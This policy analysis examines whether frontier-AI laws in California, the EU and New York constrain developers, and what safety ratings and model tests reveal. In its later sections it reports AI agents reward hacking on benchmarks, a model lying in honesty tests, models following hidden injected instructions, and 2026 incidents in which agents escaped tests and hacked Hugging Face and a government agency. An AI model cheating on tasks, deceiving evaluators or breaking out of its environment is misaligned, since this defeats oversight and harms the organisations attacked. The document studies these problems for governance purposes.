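A company's best model is often not yet available to the public. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI also used more recent models internally before release. The paper cites METR's finding that in early 2026 companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Companies need some of this time for testing, so the delay isn't evidence of avoidance. But the models can already do real work before release, including research on their successors.

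SB 53 applies from the start of training and explicitly covers internal use. EU duties depend on "placing on the market", but under the Commission's guidelines a provider may have to notify the Commission of a model meant for sale before training begins. The guidelines also treat a model that never leaves the company as being on the market if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others, or if its use affects people's rights in the EU.

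| Situation | California SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model for sale | The safety framework applies | Notification, and risk assessment from the start of the main training run |
| Six months of internal use before release | About two confidential summaries on the default schedule | Risk assessment continues |
| Internal use that customers' services depend on | A summary every three months by default | The duties apply |
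| Research use only, with no plan to release | A summary every three months by default | Disputed, and possibly no duties |

The last case is the most likely way to avoid European duties. The act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Pistillo considers it unsettled whether the act covers models used only internally, but gives an argument that it does. Under the act's preamble, a model counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. An in-house research agent could be such a system. A company whose internal model writes the code for its products might also struggle to argue that customers don't depend on the model.

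The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. If a company sells one version and keeps a more capable version for its researchers, the duties cover both. To avoid the duties by keeping a model internal, the company would have to start a new training run for a model it never meant to sell.

California's rule also has gaps. A company must summarise only "any assessment" of the risks from internal use, on any reasonable schedule it chooses. It can also give a model to an outside firm mainly for development or evaluation without publishing a transparency report, because the act doesn't count this as deployment. The state could require a full assessment before staff use a model extensively, and could require companies to get its approval before changing the schedule. European legislators could start the duties when a model passes the threshold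 or when staff first use it for real work, whichever comes first.

### Writing a framework that is hard to breach

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own safety framework, so a company can best avoid penalties by making promises too vague to break. xAI's August 2025 framework set a measurable limit, saying the company would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than "1 out of 20" restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. Meta's February 2025 framework was vaguer, saying the company would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios in the framework. Meta has since published a newer framework.

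If a model answered 80 out of 1,000 restricted queries, it would exceed xAI's limit of 5%, and California's Attorney General could prove this from the test records. To prove that a model had crossed Meta's threshold, he would have to show that nobody could have carried out the scenario with other tools, including a competitor's model. That threshold also becomes harder to cross whenever a competitor releases a dangerous model, because the next one is less likely to be the only tool that makes the scenario possible.

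*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. The paper also notes that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53.

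The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows how ambiguity can help a company's defence. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company is "activating the associated safeguards". But modelrepublic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points to an admission on page 29 that the safeguards may not appear to meet the standard in OpenAI's framework. This does not show that OpenAI chose the framework's wording to avoid liability.

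A promise with numerical limits is easier to enforce but can still be a poor one. xAI chose its own test questions, and a model that refuses them may still answer if someone gets around its safeguards. The same framework allowed xAI to deploy a model that lied in almost half the cases in an honesty test.

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed a numerical emissions test while defeating its purpose. The company installed software in about 11 million cars that detected when they were being tested, and some of them emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. But this was fraud, and Volkswagen paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion in the United States. An AI developer might likewise violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements if it secretly prepared a model for its safety test and then claimed to have met its framework.

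Other diesel cars are a closer comparison for lawful avoidance. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, reported that 15 modern diesel cars driven on the road emitted on average about seven times the European emissions limit. Part of the excess came from software that the EU's top court later judged illegal, but the laboratory test was also gentler than ordinary driving. The EU added a road test in 2017 and at first allowed new models to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

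An AI regulator could similarly choose the test questions itself and keep them secret. But there is no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, whereas an inspector can measure nitrogen oxides in grams. Legislators can still require measurable thresholds and a named person who decides whether a model has crossed them. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This suggests that companies could be more precise than they are.

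### Moving training or release elsewhere

New York's RAISE Act covers models that operate even "in part" in the state, as Cooley notes, so a developer that still sells there gains little by moving its computers elsewhere. The EU's duties also apply wherever the provider is based. California's SB 53 has no express territorial limit, but the state's courts generally presume that its laws don't apply beyond its borders. A company that trained a model in Texas and used it only there could therefore argue that SB 53 doesn't cover that use.

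A developer can avoid the duties more effectively by withholding a model from a market, as Meta did in Europe, than by moving its computers, but it loses the customers in that market. No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved its training to escape one of these laws.

Polluting industries have faced a similar choice for decades. Michael Greenstone's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002) compares American counties under strict and lenient air-quality rules. Between 1972 and 1987, the strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. The national loss was probably smaller, since some of the jobs may have moved to the lenient counties.

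Fewer companies seem to have gone abroad. Rema Hanna's *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010) finds that the same law led regulated multinationals to increase their foreign output by 9% and foreign assets by 5.3%. The most heavily regulated companies did not favour developing countries, where they might have expected the weakest rules.

A strict rule for one industry can have a larger effect. In 2009 the United States cut its limit for lead in the air to a tenth of the old level. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (2022), found that exports of used batteries to Mexico then rose sharply and that Mexican recycling plants increased production. Babies' health at birth worsened within two miles of those plants.

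AI training should be easier to move abroad than a smelter, because a company can rent computers in another country while its researchers stay where they are. American air-quality rules apply where a factory emits pollution, so a company could move the factory and still sell to the same customers, but AI laws that apply wherever a company sells its models remove much of that advantage. The present disclosure duties also cost little compared with training a frontier model. A long mandatory delay or a ban on certain research would give developers a much stronger reason to leave, especially for models they use only internally. To prevent developers from avoiding the duties by moving, a law could cover all of a developer's frontier models, wherever it trains or uses them, as a condition of selling any of them in the territory.

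## Whether the weakest developers improved: evidence from outside safety ratings

If minimum standards work, the least careful developers should become safer once the laws take effect, and improve more than companies the laws don't cover. Nobody can observe a company's risk directly, but outside groups grade AI companies on their safety practices. One such rating, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, began before any of the frontier laws applied. Between its last two editions, scores fell for four of the five lowest-scoring companies and rose only for Meta.

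### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It released the first edition of its index in December 2024, with 42 indicators, according to the United Nations University. Anthropic came first with a C. The other five companies received a D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Three more editions followed, in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. At the start of December 2026, the institute's website did not list a newer one.

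The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* compares nine companies on 37 indicators. Institute staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, news reports and safety benchmarks, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Not every expert graded every domain, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to points (4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C, 0 for an F), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

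| Developer | EU code; California's SB 53 | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed; covered | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Signed; covered | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Signed; covered | D+ (1.55) | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Refused; probably covered | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
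| Z.ai | Not signed; not covered | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba | Not signed; uncertain | Not rated | Not rated | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter; covered | D− (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not signed; not covered | Not rated | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Signed; not covered | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | F (0.33) |

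A tiny change in score can change the letter grade. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 points to just below the 2.3 boundary, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C. (The July 2026 edition gives it a C in the grade table but a C+ in the text.) xAI would have avoided an F with another 0.05 points.

Ranks can mislead too. In December 2025, only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth. Meta then rose from sixth to fourth, but it would have come fourth even with its old score, because the scores of the companies around it all fell.

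When the institute published the December 2025 edition, Cumming (2025) wrote in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that the top performers were widening their lead over the other companies. The gap widened again in July 2026, mainly because the others did worse. The average score of the top three fell from 2.35 to 2.32, while that of the next five fell from 1.08 to 0.84. Mistral, which the institute rated for the first time, scored below all eight.

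### Grades by legal position

The companies' grades bear little relation to their legal positions. Mistral signed the whole EU Code of Practice and ranked last. xAI, an American company that must meet all of SB 53's duties, signed the code's safety chapter but fell from fourth to seventh. Meta refused to sign any of the code and was the only company whose score rose. The three Chinese companies signed none of the code, are largely not covered by the American laws, and all scored lower than before.

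Companies may decide whether to sign the code for reasons that have little to do with safety. Meta objected to the code's legal uncertainty and scope, and a European developer such as Mistral may value good relations with the European Commission. These motives are a more likely explanation for the contrast between the two companies than the possibility that signing makes a company less careful.

The American laws look slightly better when the comparison is with China. Between the last two editions, the five American companies' scores fell by an average of 0.08 points and the three Chinese companies' by 0.30. But chance alone could easily have produced this difference of 0.22 points, because six of the 56 possible groups of three among these eight companies have an average fall of at least 0.30.

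The comparison also reverses for safety frameworks, the domain that the laws target most directly. Based on letter grades, the American companies gained an average of 0.04 points and the Chinese companies 0.23. The whole Chinese gain came from Alibaba, which moved from an F to a D− without publishing a framework. Reviewers gave it some credit for having a dedicated safety team.

### Why the grades cannot show what the laws did

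The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for five months. The European Commission could not fine anyone for another two months, and the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. A company that behaves better only under threat of a penalty had little reason to change by then.

The previous edition is not a clean baseline from before the laws either, because its evidence runs to 8 November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). By then the EU's duties had applied for three months and Governor Newsom had signed SB 53, so a company that prepared early would already have improved. Meta made its largest gain, 0.41 points, between the first two editions, before any of these laws applied. Some of that gain may reflect a change in the index itself, because the institute had also cut the number of indicators from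 42 to 33.

The grading scale stayed the same between the two latest editions, but two of the eight reviewers left and one joined. If four people grade a domain and a new reviewer grades a company one full letter lower than the person they replaced did, the company's average for that domain falls by 0.25 points even though it has done nothing differently. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how the six reviewers who served both times changed their grades.

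The institute also added two indicators on current harms, one about how companies respond to serious incidents and one about military use. Meta's grade for current harms fell from D+ to D−, and one reviewer cited its record on children's safety. Meta's overall improvement might have been larger with the old indicators.

The survey probably affected the scores more. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer it, and they took the bottom four places. xAI had answered the previous survey, and its score fell. Meta answered this survey but not the previous one, and its score rose. Sixteen of the survey's questions were about whistleblowing, which counts towards governance, and taking part in the survey is an indicator of information sharing. Going by the letter grades, governance and information sharing account for about three quarters of xAI's fall. Information sharing was also Meta's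 largest gain.

xAI may really have become less careful, or it may only have stopped answering questions. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also can't verify companies' claims, and it doesn't rate how well they protect their model weights because they rarely disclose enough about it.

Some of the grades also include the laws whose effect one would want to measure. Signing the EU code is one of the ten indicators of information sharing, so Mistral came last despite getting credit for signing. Reviewers received a description of China's regulations for the Chinese companies, and the institute says the ratings of all three largely reflect that regulatory environment. A new Chinese law could therefore raise a company's grade before the company changed anything.

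Finally, publicity could have the same effect as a law. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or dealings with regulators. In December 2025 the institute advised Meta to complete the survey, and in 2026 Meta did so without needing a new legal duty.

### A comparison that would tell more

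A better test would follow one company across a legal threshold. If Mistral grew past SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds, most of the act's duties would begin to apply to it at a known time. Researchers could then compare how its safety practices changed with how they changed at a similar company that stayed below the threshold. The same reviewers would have to grade both companies each time, ideally from documents with the names removed. One case would prove little, but several might prove more, and Epoch AI's projections suggest that many more models will cross the compute threshold by 2030.

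Researchers could also compare practices within one company. SB 53 requires a safety framework but not watermarks on AI-generated images, and the index has indicators for both. If a covered company improved its framework and neglected watermarking, while companies outside the law showed no such pattern, the law would be a likely cause. A general change of attitude or a tougher panel of reviewers should affect both indicators.

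The published domain grades allow only a rough version of this test. Meta's grade for safety frameworks rose by 0.4 points while its grade for current harms fell by 0.6, which is the pattern the law might produce. xAI's grade for frameworks fell by 0.3 and its grade for current harms stayed at zero, which does not fit that pattern. The institute could make the test much more precise by having its reviewers score each indicator separately.

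An edition of the safety ratings published in the second half of 2027 would be the first to cover a full year in which European regulators could fine developers, and several months in which New York's law was in force. Illinois's audits don't start until 2028.

### Scores for the written frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, graded only what companies promise in their published safety frameworks. They adapted their 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if its treatment is exemplary, with firm commitments scoring higher than vague ones.

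The twelve frameworks scored between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. OpenAI received 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no framework that the researchers could score.

Meta and xAI, which both do badly in the AI Safety Index, scored the highest of the twelve companies on describing how a catastrophe might happen, with 41% and 31%. But xAI scored only 5% on measures to reduce risks, the lowest of all, and Meta scored only 15% on governance.

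The choice of evidence also affects which developers look careless. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, covers safety research and other practices as well as frameworks. It gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, though Meta scored slightly higher on frameworks alone.

These results are not fully independent of the index. The institute's own reviewers grade the frameworks, but they use SaferAI's indicators and evidence. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. Their study is mainly a baseline. It scores the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, before the EU's duties or SB 53 applied, and they intend to keep the method fixed so that later scores will be comparable.

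Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index covers several of the same companies but measures disclosure more broadly, including disclosure about training data and computing power. The average score in its December 2025 edition was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, and xAI tied for last place with 14. The researchers changed the indicators and the companies between editions, so the drop overstates any real decline. The 2025 edition came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it is another useful baseline.

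### Fuller documents and changes in conduct

The laws have probably affected what companies write. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Meta and xAI had already published frameworks in 2025 after making voluntary commitments, so the laws can explain only what the two companies added later.

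Meta's additions were useful but left out important points. Reviewers praised its description of threats, and its grade for frameworks rose from D+ to C−. But they found that Meta did not disclose its risk thresholds and gave its board no power over releases. At xAI, reviewers could not find anyone with defined authority to make safety decisions, or any rule linking a crossed risk threshold to a release decision. SB 53 covers xAI and requires frameworks to address internal governance, the area where reviewers found these gaps.

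A company can earn a better grade for a fuller document even if it promises less. Anthropic's grade for frameworks rose from C+ to B− in the same edition in which a reviewer complained that its retreat from its pledge to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". According to the institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or abandoned similar commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

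There is less evidence about conduct. Meta ran more internal and external tests than before, and its bug bounty programme now covers some catastrophic risks. Its grade for risk assessment rose from D to D+. The same reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former insider, which could discourage others from raising concerns.

xAI's grade for risk assessment fell from D to D−. Reviewers found no tests of whether its models could automate AI research and little effort to bring out their full abilities in the tests it did run. The institute saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. SB 53 clearly applies to xAI and only probably to Meta, so the company with the more certain duties did worse.

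Even the best-rated companies lacked some precautions. For the models the institute assessed, none of the nine had run a human uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model's help. Almost none had obtained a fully independent review of its safety tests.

A company may also have a good framework and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, even though it had promised in its framework to share test results. Grok 4 also exceeded the capability thresholds for cyberattacks in an earlier draft of the framework, and the final version, published the following month, no longer contained them.

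Mistral's public documents may make it look worse than it is. It received an F for frameworks because it had not published one. But signatories of the EU code give their frameworks to the AI Office and needn't publish them in full, so outsiders can't tell whether Mistral has a confidential framework or none. Even so, it also did badly on safety benchmarks, and the institute reports that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI.

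### How the models behave in tests

Researchers can test the models themselves instead of relying on company documents. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it has reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks. One benchmark gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures how often the agents cheat to get a good score, which is known as reward hacking.

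iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The first three results fit the index, but the fourth does not, because Google DeepMind has the third-highest grade. Its newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs. One grade for the whole company hides this difference between its models.

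The ranking also depends on which danger is measured. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in the material it was given, and followed them in 2.3% of cases within 15 attacks. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL followed them in 94.3% of cases.

Low failure rates can still leave a persistent attacker with good odds. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological misuse failed in 2.9% of single attempts. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once.

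Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings, but it also does private evaluations for AI companies and developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's poor result suggests that the partnership did not lead to favourable treatment, at least on that test. The tracker is too new to show whether any company improved under the laws. Repeated tests on the same benchmarks could show changes in models that no framework would reveal, but they would show less about a company's conduct, such as how it guards model weights or supervises its agents before release.

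### Serious incidents at the best-rated companies

Several of the most serious known incidents of 2026 involved the companies with the best grades. OpenAI, which ranked second, ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic, which ranked first, disclosed that its models had entered three outside organisations. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government agency in June. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82* calls the hack the first known attack on a government agency by a rogue AI. An opinion article in Common Dreams, *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, says that Google, whose AI laboratory ranked third, has also reported hacking incidents.

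None of this affected the July grades, because the companies and governments disclosed the incidents after the cutoff for evidence. OpenAI had the best marks for risk assessment, but the reviewers had warned of a related weakness in their comments. OpenAI had told the institute that outside testers finished their work only after staff had been using a model widely, and the institute advised the company to assess the risks before broad internal use.

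The best-rated companies may appear more often in the news partly because they look for incidents and admit them. Suppose two companies each have ten agent escapes a year. If one notices eight and discloses them all, while the other notices one and doesn't disclose it, the more careful company has eight publicly known incidents and the other has none. This can't be the whole explanation, since Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

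A developer's risk depends on its capability as well as its safety habits. A weak agent that escapes from a test may not be able to break into anything, and a company that runs many strong agents has more chances for something to go wrong. OpenAI could therefore add more to the total risk than xAI even if xAI has worse safety habits.

The index uses capability mainly to decide which companies to include and then grades their practices, rather than combining the two factors. It also gives information sharing the same weight as risk assessment, so a company can partly make up for poor testing by publishing more. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes, the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

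In July 2026, a regulator that inspected only companies graded F would have visited xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral but not OpenAI or Anthropic. It would also have missed companies without a grade, such as Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and Safe Superintelligence. The institute chose the nine companies it graded mainly from a public leaderboard of models on 11 April 2026.
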